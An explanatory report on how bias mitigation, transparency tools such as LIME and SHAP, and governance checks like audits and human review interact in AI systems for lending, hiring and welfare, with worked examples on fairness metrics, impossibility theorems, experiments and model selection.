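# How bias mitigation, transparency and governance affect one another in deployed AI systems

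## What are bias mitigation, transparency and governance in a deployed AI system?

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Such a system usually relies on a statistical model, which is software that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to score new ones. If the past cases reflect discrimination, or if the model predicts less accurately for some people than others, its scores can put women, ethnic minorities and other groups at a disadvantage.

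Organisations rely on three kinds of safeguard against this. Bias mitigation, or debiasing, changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce differences between groups. Transparency lets people see how the system works or why it produced a particular result. Governance is the loosest of the three terms. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the rules, practices and technologies that guide AI through its development and use, a definition broad enough to include the other two. In lending, hiring and welfare, it mostly means the people and institutions that check a system and can have it changed.

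### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan at 10% interest. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system to make decisions. It bought its credit model from a provider, the company that supplies the system. The model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate that she has an 88% chance of repaying.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows how a bank could turn that number into a decision, in a deliberately simplified example that counts interest as the bank's only gain and the whole loan as its loss if the borrower defaults. The bank expects to gain €880 (88% of €1,000 in interest) and lose €1,200 (12% of the €10,000 loan), so it turns her down. At 10% interest, the bank would break even if her chance of repayment were about 91%.

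Debiasing could have changed the applicant's result through the records that trained the model, the training itself, or the 91% cutoff. Once the bank has refused her, an explanation tool may show that her existing debts counted most against her. A loan officer may then read the file and overrule the model. Months later, an outside auditor would compare thousands of decisions, rather than examine hers individually, to see whether the bank refused women more often than men.

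The auditor also has to decide what to test. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that a fairness test on approvals and refusals evaluates the model together with the approval cutoff. Such a test can miss unreliable probabilities that a bank also uses for pricing or internal monitoring.

### Three places to reduce bias

Protected characteristics are traits, such as sex, race or nationality, on which the law forbids discrimination. Deleting them from the data does not remedy bias, because a model can often predict the missing trait from other features, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains. Such a feature is called a proxy, and a postcode that correlates with ethnicity is one example. Developers therefore intervene at one of three stages.

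**Before training, developers can reweight the data.** *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) describes giving each combination of group and outcome a weight that makes group and outcome statistically independent in the training records. Suppose half of a bank's past borrowers were women and half of all borrowers repaid. If sex and repayment were unrelated, women who repaid would make up 25% of the records. If they actually make up only 20%, each of their records gets a weight of 1.25.

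**During training, developers can add a fairness term.** Training normally minimizes prediction error. The fairness term also penalizes differences between groups, and developers use a setting to fix how much accuracy they will give up to reduce those differences.

After training, the bank can leave the model unchanged and apply a different cutoff to each group, sometimes randomizing decisions for applicants near the cutoff. To do this, it must know each applicant's group, which the law often restricts.

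Each stage of bias mitigation has drawbacks. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that altered data works with any model but may lose useful patterns. A fairness term usually strikes the best balance between accuracy and fairness, but developers must build it into a specific type of model. Adjusting outputs requires no retraining, which suits systems already in use, but it can make predictions worse.

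In practice, a team's access to a model often determines how it can reduce bias. A team that can only run cases through a finished model and see the results has to adjust the outputs, according to *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes an open toolkit of debiasing methods. Many deployers that buy a model are in that position, but researchers have studied output methods least. Of the 341 publications surveyed in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 covered methods that change the training, 123 covered methods that change the data and only 56 covered methods that change the outputs (some covered more than one type).

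### Readable models, explanations and disclosure

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) repeats the standard example, a readable model of deaths from pneumonia. It contained a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. The researchers could catch the rule because they could read it.

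Many credit models are too large for a person to read, so developers use post-hoc explanations, in which a separate tool explains a single output after the model has produced it. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a weight.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For the refused applicant, it would work like this:

1. Generate many variants of her application, with some features changed or blanked out.
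2. Run every variant through the bank's model and record the score.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls off quickly the less it resembles her real application.
4. Fit a simple linear formula with only a few features to these weighted results.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves for cases close to hers and may be quite wrong for somebody else. Darapaneni and colleagues also cite evidence that small changes to the input can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

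*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and measures how the prediction changes as each feature becomes known. For example, a model with two features might predict an average repayment chance of 80%, but 74% for an applicant when only her income is known, 70% when only her debts are known, and 60% when both are known. If income is added first, it accounts for 6 points of the drop and debt for 14. If debt is added first, each accounts for 10. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income gets −8 and debt −12, which add up to the full 20-point drop.

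Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of adding up feature weights in this way meets three conditions, including that the weights sum exactly to the prediction. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee that these conditions are met. Both tools describe the model's arithmetic, not what causes a borrower to default.

Public disclosure is aimed at outsiders. A provider may publish a "model card" with error rates for each group, or a deployer may publish a summary of an audit. These documents describe how the system performs overall but contain nothing about the refused applicant's own file. To learn about that, she needs a right to reasons. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In the EU, a new consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Under the directive, a borrower assessed by automated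 processing can demand human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, according to a summary by the European Parliament. National governments must first write this right into their own law, and Spain had not done so by early October 2026, as Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported.

### Who does the checking

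The most immediate check is human oversight, in which a person can accept, change or reject the system's recommendation. *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system built on 1.3 million loan records, leaves the final judgment to a reviewer. One good reason to do this is that the model makes many mistakes. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it assigns the higher risk to the defaulter about 71% of the time. Whether reviewers catch the mistakes has to be tested.

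In an internal review, a team within the provider or the deployer tests the model before launch and monitors it afterwards. The team can examine the whole system, but it answers to the same management as the people who built the model. In a bias audit, someone other than the team that built the system tests its results by group. An auditor from outside the organisation is more independent but usually has less access to the system.

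Independent audits can be worthwhile despite their drawbacks. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a public audit of commercial face classifiers that found high error rates for darker-skinned women. A year later, the companies it named had cut those errors substantially, but a company it didn't name had not.

Regulators are the least involved in individual cases. They can demand documents, set tests and punish failures, but they often leave the first check to the industry. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, providers of most high-risk systems carry out the required pre-sale assessment themselves.

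An audit that looks only at results can also miss how a model reached them. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary lending models. One used race, or a stand-in for it, to improve its predictions, and the other used only income, which happened to differ by race. The scores, outcomes and group memberships matched exactly, so no test based on those three things could distinguish the models, although most people would judge them very differently.

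### What the auditor can measure

Suppose the auditor has data on 3,000 past borrowers in each of two groups. Audits like this generally use old loans because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The model either flags a borrower as a likely defaulter or doesn't, and the borrower either defaults or repays. A table of the number of borrowers in each of the four combinations is called a confusion matrix.

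| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted (true positives) | 1,050 | 420 |
| Flagged, repaid (false positives) | 700 | 280 |
| Not flagged, defaulted (false negatives) | 450 | 180 |
| Not flagged, repaid (true negatives) | 800 | 2,120 |

All the usual measures of fairness compare some fraction of these numbers across the groups.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
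|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ everyone | 58% | 23% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all who repaid | 47% | 12% |
| False positive share | False positives ÷ everyone | 23% | 9% |
| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ all flagged | 40% | 40% |

Statistical parity means that equal shares of each group are flagged, and here the shares are far apart. The adverse impact ratio, used in US employment practice, measures the same gap using selections instead of flags. It divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group. The model would approve 42% of group A and 77% of group B, a ratio of 0.54. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under the "four-fifths rule" a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

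Checking calibration takes more than one confusion matrix, because calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a cutoff. A score is calibrated if the predicted risk matches the actual default rate in every group. For example, among borrowers given a 30% risk, 30% default in group A and 30% in group B.

The model looks even-handed if we compare false discovery rates, since 40% of its flags are wrong in each group. But a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, so the model looks very unfair if we compare false positive rates.

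### Why the measures conflict

This is not an oddity of the example. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that defaults. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who default, so 1 − PPV is the false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model flags.

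The identity follows from the definitions of these rates. True positives make up a fraction p × TPR of the group, and there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives false positives as a fraction of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the fraction that repaid, gives the false positive rate.

In the example PPV is 60% and TPR is 70% for both groups, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B:

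- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.47
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.12

Every term on the right side of the equation except the base rate is the same between groups, so the false positive rates must differ. The developers could equalise them only by letting PPV or TPR differ between groups.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, and with rates that far apart, an imperfect tool could not have both equally reliable labels and equal error rates for the two groups.

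Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result, that risk scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to a panel of loan officers and to a model.

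Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the model may still fail a criterion not on the list. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, found a way around the original result. Base rates depend partly on behaviour, which an institution can change by changing the consequences of its decisions. But their solution may require attaching different consequences to the same decision depending on a person's group, which many people would also call unfair.

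### Someone has to choose

The choice of fairness measure affects profit as well as error rates. Hardt and colleagues tested lending rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, comparing each rule's profit with what a lender could earn under no fairness constraint. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of that profit. Cutoffs that approved the same share of reliable borrowers in every group, which amounts to equal false positive rates, kept 92.8%. Equalizing error rates for unreliable borrowers as well kept 80.2%, and statistical parity kept 69.8%. The data are old and the lender is hypothetical, so the exact percentages would not apply to a bank today. Still, the single cutoff cost the lender almost nothing but left reliable Black borrowers much less likely than others to qualify.

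A bank cannot work out from these figures alone which fairness rule to adopt. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the mathematics supports this view, since it shows the trade-offs of each option but gives no reason to prefer one. But a debiasing method needs a target, and choosing one is a governance decision made before any audit. A developer who accepts a toolkit's default setting has decided, perhaps without noticing, which applicants will bear the model's mistakes. A bank's board, a regulator or a city government can make the same decision openly and answer for it. Amsterdam faced this choice with a welfare model.

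## How can one tell whether two safeguards help or hinder each other?

A city that debiases a welfare model, publishes how it works and has caseworkers check its output sees only the combined result of all three safeguards. If the gap between groups is still wide, officials can't tell whether the debiasing failed or the caseworkers undid it. To find out, they need to know what happens when one of the safeguards is missing.

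### The two-by-two experiment

The most direct method is to try every combination. Suppose a bank wants to test debiasing and human review. It measures the gap between men's and women's approval rates, and it assigns applications at random to four arms. In this invented example, the gaps come out as follows, in percentage points:

| | No human review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 20 | 18 |
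| Debiasing | 8 | 12 |

Debiasing alone cuts the gap by 12 points and review alone cuts it by 2. If the effects simply added up, the two together would cut it by 14 points and leave a gap of 6. The actual gap with both is 12, which is 6 points wider. This difference is the interaction effect:

12 − 8 − 18 + 20 = +6

Since a smaller gap is better, a plus sign means that the safeguards hinder each other, and a minus sign means that they reinforce each other. Here, review helps a little on its own but undoes part of the gain from debiasing, widening the gap from 8 points to 12. Perhaps loan officers overrule the debiased model in favour of the kind of applicant they are used to approving. The four numbers can't confirm that, so the bank would have to check which recommendations the officers changed.

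Even when the interaction is positive, the bank may do best to keep both safeguards. If the gap with both had been 7 points, the interaction would be +1, but using both would still give the smallest gap. Overlap alone can make the interaction positive, because review cannot remove a bias that debiasing has already removed.

Whether two safeguards appear to help or hinder each other can also depend on whether their effects are expected to add or multiply. Debiasing alone leaves 40% of the original gap and review alone leaves 90%. If the effects add, the two together should leave 30%, or 6 points. If they multiply, the two should leave 36%, or 7.2 points. A gap of 7 points would therefore be worse than expected under the first calculation and slightly better under the second. The 12-point gap in the table is worse than expected under both, which indicates that the safeguards hinder each other.

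Interaction effects take a lot of data to measure because the errors in all four gaps accumulate. With 500 men and 500 women in each arm and approval rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points for each gap and about 12 for the interaction, so the bank's +6 could easily be due to chance. To reduce the interaction's margin to 6 points, the bank would need about 17,000 applications instead of 4,000. It would also need many loan officers, since each officer's habits affect every file that officer handles.

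### Experiments with an arm missing

Some studies that combine safeguards report only which approach did best. IEEE Computer Society's *A New Standard for Ethical Hiring* (2025) describes work by Christopher Harris of the University of Northern Colorado, who tested fairness toolkits and human reviewers against age bias in hiring, first separately and then together. The combination did best. But a combination can do best even when its safeguards partly duplicate each other, as in the example with a 7-point gap, so this kind of result is weak evidence that two safeguards reinforce each other.

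Other studies omit a condition needed to tell whether two safeguards affect each other. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish (2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions in three ways: alone, with AI recommendations balanced between groups, and with the same recommendations plus a visual explanation of possible ethnic bias. Decisions were marginally fairer with the explanations than with the balanced recommendations alone. No participant saw the explanations with unbalanced recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether debiasing a system makes explanations more or less effective.

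*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) used far more data, from 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a recommender system listed 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list before searching the CV database or skip it. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Who chose the candidates | Average ratio |
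|---|---|
| AI alone (its top-ranked candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list, then searched | 0.854 |

The paper's figures show that the recruiter and the AI together did better than either alone. They don't establish its conclusion that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts", because calculating a sum would require the ratio with neither a recruiter nor an AI. That ratio can't be measured, since somebody has to choose the candidates.

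Even the narrower claim is uncertain. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. The AI's top candidates had an average ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. That difference of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter acted. The difference between recruiters with and without the AI was 0.041 (the paper's text gives 0.063, which doesn't match its averages). Much of the apparent benefit could therefore come from differences between the vacancies, which random assignment would have addressed.

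*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment that covers all the combinations, testing explanations alone, disclosures alone and both together. It also separates bias that comes from a protected characteristic from bias that comes from a proxy, which is useful because a safeguard may work on one and fail on the other. However, explanations and disclosures are both forms of transparency, so the experiment does not test how transparency combines with debiasing.

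### How rare these experiments are

Researchers seldom test safeguards together. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) writes that they usually pick one or two aims, develop a technical solution and show an improvement on those aims, but rarely check the others. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework*, make the same criticism of how models are tested in high-stakes fields. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a survey of six requirements including fairness, transparency and human oversight, calls for more work on how they depend on one another.

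These are experts' impressions of the literature, and a count of papers would be better evidence. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) provide a count for a different divide, the one between AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as discrimination, and AI safety, which deals mostly with risks from more capable systems. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that about 95% did not engage with the other field. This suggests that researchers in the two fields work separately, but it doesn't show how often they study safeguards together, because a paper could ignore AI safety and still test debiasing together with human review.

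In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in core business processes. Ten mentioned siloed departments and poor communication, and six mentioned a lack of systematic bias testing. A company that doesn't routinely test for bias has no baseline for judging a second safeguard.

Cresswell searched the literature for conflicts among five aims (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty) and found documented cases for every pair in which pursuing one aim harmed the other. For example, an explanation tool may describe a model more faithfully for one group than for another, so that users trust the model's predictions more for some people than for others. Explanations can also hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic. For fairness and explainability,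 Cresswell gives only examples of explanations damaging fairness, and none of debiasing damaging explanations.

Cresswell looked only for harm, so the review can't show how often safeguards help each other. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists case studies of both help and harm, including one in which fairness and robustness improved together.

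Most of the conflicts that Cresswell lists are also side effects, which differ from interaction effects. A side effect occurs when one safeguard harms or benefits another's goal, such as when a debiasing method makes explanations less accurate. Researchers can find side effects with only two arms, as long as they measure both goals. Cresswell recommends routinely testing each change to a system against every aim, not just the one it was meant to improve.

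Few full experiments exist, so the evidence on combined safeguards comes from a mix of studies, including an economic model of a regulator and a lender, tests of lending tools and a European Commission experiment on human review. Meanwhile, organisations have to choose a system, usually by comparing finished models.

### The Pareto frontier

Suppose the bank has three models, again invented:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
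|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15 points |
| 2 | 83% | 6 points |
| 3 | 82% | 9 points |

Model 2 "dominates" Model 3, meaning it is better on both goals, so a bank that cares only about accuracy and the gap has no reason to pick Model 3. Models 1 and 2 form the Pareto frontier, the options that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another.

Model 2 is 2 points less accurate than Model 1, but it narrows the gap by 9 points. The bank should choose Model 2 if it is willing to give up at least 1 point of accuracy to narrow the gap by 4.5 points.

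The frontier also depends on which goals the bank counts. Suppose Model 3 is a short rule list and the other two models are too large to read. If the bank adds readability as a third goal, Model 3 joins the frontier because neither of the others is as readable. As a bank adds goals, it can usually rule out fewer models.

A frontier covers only the models that somebody has built. A new model with 85% accuracy and a 5-point gap would dominate both Model 1 and Model 2, and the trade-off between them would no longer matter. This is why US lawyers and regulators are interested in less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the same business purpose with a smaller gap. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a way to look for them that takes few resources. A lender first turns its aims into measures, such as access to credit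 and harm to minority borrowers. It then trains several types of model, instead of only adjusting the settings of one, checks the features for proxies and plots the trade-offs. They also report that an earlier debiasing project on mortgage models reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% with no loss of accuracy, which would mean that the original models were not on the frontier.

Small differences on such a plot may be noise. If the bank tests its models on 1,000 loans, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than 2 points, so Model 3 might well be more accurate than Model 2 on the next 1,000 loans.

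### Turning several goals into one ranking

A plot gets hard to read with more than two or three goals. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) ranks the options instead. The simplest version is a weighted sum, in which the bank scores each option against every goal on a common scale, gives each goal a weight, and adds up the weighted scores.

Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to model a hospital's choice among ten AI diagnostic tools that differed in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools with five methods under four sets of weights, each meant to reflect a realistic setting, and then varied the weights to see how the rankings changed. The scenarios are simulated, so the weights don't come from a panel of doctors or patients.

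The other methods turn goals into a ranking in different ways. TOPSIS compares each option's distance from an imaginary best and worst option, according to *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020). The analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, asks decision-makers to compare goals two at a time. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) argues that this gives more consistent weights than asking for them directly. Even consistent weights still reflect the priorities of the people who set them. In *AHP–Gaussian To Enhance Model Selection Based On Multiple Fairness Criteria*, Minatel, dos Santos and colleagues use a form of AHP to choose models on several fairness measures at once when those measures conflict.

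The bank's three models show how much depends on them. For each goal, the best model scores 1, the worst scores 0, and any model in between scores in proportion to its position between the two. Model 3 is again the only readable one.

| Weights for accuracy, small gap and readability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | **0.50** | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.40 | **0.53** | 0.47 |
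| 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.60** |

Each model ranks first under one of the three sets of weights, and all three sets look reasonable. Shifting a tenth of the total weight from accuracy to the gap drops Model 1 from first place to last.

The ranking can change even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the bank also considers a poor fourth model that is unreadable and has 70% accuracy and a 10-point gap. Under the first set of weights, Model 3 now scores 0.80, Model 2 scores 0.73 and Model 1 stays at 0.50, which reverses their original order. The new model widens the range of accuracies being compared, so the difference between 85% and 82% now hardly affects the scores.

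Specialists call this rank reversal. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) describes software that tests for it, on the view that a reliable method should keep the same winner under such changes. The bank could prevent the reversal by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, say at 50% and 100% for accuracy, but it would then have to justify those numbers too.

Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore publish the weights and scales and show how changing them affects the result. The same applies to a single score like the one Nguyen and colleagues propose, which combines explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and sustainability. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell whether a model scored well because it is fair or because it uses little energy.

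### Fairness as a fixed limit

A weighted sum lets a strength on one goal make up for a weakness on another. With enough weight on accuracy, a bank could justify a gap of almost any size. The bank could instead set a limit on the gap, reject every model that exceeds it and choose the best of the rest. With a 10-point limit, it would reject Model 1 and pick Model 2, the more accurate of the remaining two. Developers have the same choice during training, where a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh a fairness term but not a fixed constraint.

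The two approaches can lead to different models. Suppose the bank finds a model with 84% accuracy and a 12-point gap. It belongs on the frontier between Models 1 and 2, but a bank that chooses by a weighted sum of accuracy and the gap will never select it. Moving from Model 1 to the new model lowers accuracy by 1 point and narrows the gap by 3, while moving on to Model 2 lowers accuracy by 1 more point and narrows the gap by another 6. If the first step is worthwhile under a given weighting, so is the second. A bank that only needs to keep the gap within 12 points would stop at the new model.

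A threshold separates results into pass and fail, even when they are close. The four-fifths rule, for example, flags ratios below 0.8. Kaya and Bogers show it on their graphs for illustration, but warn that it is a rule of thumb from US practice and may not suit Europe. Under this rule, recruiters who searched alone (0.813) and those who used the AI (0.854) would pass. The candidates that recruiters picked directly from the AI's list (0.791) would fail, although their ratio is closer to 0.813 than 0.854 is.

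Like a weight, a limit is a value judgement. Lowering it from 15 points to 10 reduces the accuracy the bank can achieve by 2 points, and none of the bank's models meets a limit of 5. Limits make most sense where the law or basic rights forbid trading one aim for another, and weights where such a trade is acceptable. In either case, Cresswell advises ranking the aims and choosing the measures before development starts, with the people subject to the model involved. A team that sets its weights after seeing the results can make almost any model score highest.

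### Laws, before and after

Governments rarely assign laws at random, so researchers often compare results before and after a law takes effect. They need consistent data from both periods and a way to rule out other causes.

The Jobindex data show how easily other changes can be mistaken for the effect of a safeguard. The ratio for the AI's top candidates rose by about 0.002 a month, or more than 0.05 over the 27 months of the study, although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the mix of men and women in the CV database had changed. Recruiters who searched without the AI came close to parity in the last two months, which no training explains. If Denmark had introduced mandatory bias audits halfway through the study, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the audits seem responsible for both improvements.

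The way people measure bias may change too. In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender and removed names and photos from search results, to keep recruiters from taking gender into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer many users' gender from their first names. Their findings held when they used only self-reported gender, but a study spanning 2021 would have to check that any change in measured bias wasn't just the result of switching from self-reported to inferred gender. A law may also look less effective than it was because companies changed their systems before it took effect, or more effective because those with the worst results stopped using AI.

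A comparison group helps to separate a law's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the average gap falls from 20 points to 14 at lenders that a new law covers, and from 19 to 15 at lenders that it doesn't. The gap fell by 6 points at the covered lenders and by 4 at the others, so the law's estimated effect is a 2-point reduction. The arithmetic is the same as for an interaction effect (14 − 20 − 15 + 19 = −2). The estimate is right only if both sets of lenders would have improved equally without the law, which nobody can observe directly.

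Even a good estimate of a law's effect may not separate the effects of the safeguards within it. The EU's new consumer credit directive, for example, combines human intervention with an explanation. If some countries adopt it late, researchers could compare them with countries that adopted it on time, but the comparison would measure only the combined effect of the two safeguards. To separate them, researchers would need a country that required one without the other.

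## Does a model simple enough to read have to be less fair?

People usually expect a readable model to be easier to keep fair, and sometimes it is. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) includes a scorecard that a computer built from the records of credit card customers in Taiwan. It predicts default when a customer's points exceed 10. Two of the features record late payments and add 5 points each, and being a woman adds 2. Readers can see the bias by adding up the points. A man with both late payments scores 10 and passes, while a woman with the same record scores 12 and fails.

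But Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, proved that every simple rule for ranking applicants has a more complex alternative that is both more accurate and more equitable.

### Why pooling people can hurt twice

In their framework, a rule is simple if it sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average score. Dropping features from a model produces such a rule, and so does using a short decision tree.

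Suppose a bank knows whether each applicant has a high income and a clean payment record. It has 100 applicants from an advantaged group, A, and 100 from a disadvantaged group, D:

| Income | Payment record | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Clean | 95% | 60 | 20 |
| High | Missed payments | 65% | 20 | 20 |
| Low | Clean | 60% | 10 | 20 |
| Low | Missed payments | 20% | 10 | 40 |

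The bank has money for 60 loans. To keep its rule simple, it looks only at income, so all 120 high-income applicants get the same score of 85%. The bank draws lots among them, and on average, 40 loans go to group A and 20 to group D.

This rule doesn't distinguish the 20 people in group D who have high incomes and clean records from other high-income applicants, even though their chance of repaying is 95%. If the bank lent to them first and drew lots for the other 40 loans among the remaining high-income applicants, group D would get 28 loans instead of 20. The expected repayment rate would also rise from 85% to 87%.

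Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an improvement like this always exists under their assumptions. Sometimes it comes from moving weak applicants from group A back instead of moving strong applicants from group D forward. The new rule is at least as accurate and equitable as the old one however many applicants the bank accepts, and for some numbers of accepted applicants it is strictly better on both.

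### The incentive to look at group membership

If a bank sees both income and payment records, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict repayment, because the chance of repaying in each row of the table is the same for groups A and D. If the bank ignores payment records, knowing the group does help. Among high-income applicants, 87.5% of group A would repay but only 80% of group D, since fewer people in group D have clean records. A bank that cared only about repayment would then give all 60 loans to group A.

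| Rule for 60 loans | Loans to A | Loans to D | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | 40 | 20 | 85% |
| Income and group | 60 | 0 | 87.5% |
| Income, but strong applicants from D go first | 32 | 28 | 87% |
| Income and payment record | 45 | 15 | 95% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved this in general. If a rule ignores group membership and pools people with different prospects, adding group membership makes the rule more accurate and less favourable to the disadvantaged group. They point to "ban the box" policies in the US, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such policies took effect. Employers who could no longer see whether applicants had a record may have used race to guess.

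Models too complex to read can create this incentive too. A very large credit model that lacks some relevant information also treats people who differ as if they were the same, so its owner has the same reason to want data on group membership or a proxy for it.

### What the proof does not cover

The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Group membership makes no difference to an applicant's prospects once all the other features are known.
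- The better the prospects, the more heavily group A is represented. In the example, the ratio of A to D falls from 3:1 in the top row to 1:4 in the bottom row.
- No two different sets of applicants happen to have exactly the same average.
- Each cell's score is its true average, which in practice would take unlimited data.

Equity here means group D's share of the people accepted. That is close to statistical parity, so the result doesn't directly concern error rates.

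The more important limit is that the better rule may use group membership. In the example, the bank has to know who belongs to group D to put that group's strong applicants first, and the law often forbids lenders from using that information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that the law doesn't restrict the use of membership in some disadvantaged groups, such as people from poorer areas, and that lawmakers should know the downsides of a restriction.

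When the rules don't use group membership, the more complex one can be less equitable than the simple one. In the last row of the table, using both features raises repayment to 95% but leaves group D with 15 loans, 5 fewer than under the income-only rule. The same thing happens in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own worked example. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that replacing a readable model with a larger one will make decisions fairer. It shows that a better rule exists, but not that the rule is lawful, that a developer could find it or that the improvement is large.

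*SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, classes this as an intrinsic conflict. It notes that *Trade-offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021) extended the result from rankings to models that give a yes-or-no answer. The survey also describes a simpler conflict that follows from logic alone. Requiring a model to be readable rules out some models, so the best accuracy on the training data cannot rise and may fall. A fairness requirement has the same effect, and the two together may leave few good models.

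However, either requirement can help on new data, because a restricted model is less likely to memorize quirks of its training data. Some researchers have found that a fairness constraint produced shorter and more readable models. Ferry and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in practice is "complex and data-dependent". They describe one experiment that varied the number of features a model could use. The results depended mainly on how strongly the protected characteristic correlated with the other features and the outcome.

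### Many models are about equally accurate

The main reply to the theorem is model multiplicity, the fact that many different models can predict about equally well. If the best model is wrong about 10% of people, an equally accurate model could be wrong about a different 10%, and the two would disagree about up to 20% of people. One may be much fairer than the other, or much easier to read. The search for fairer lending models depends on the same fact.

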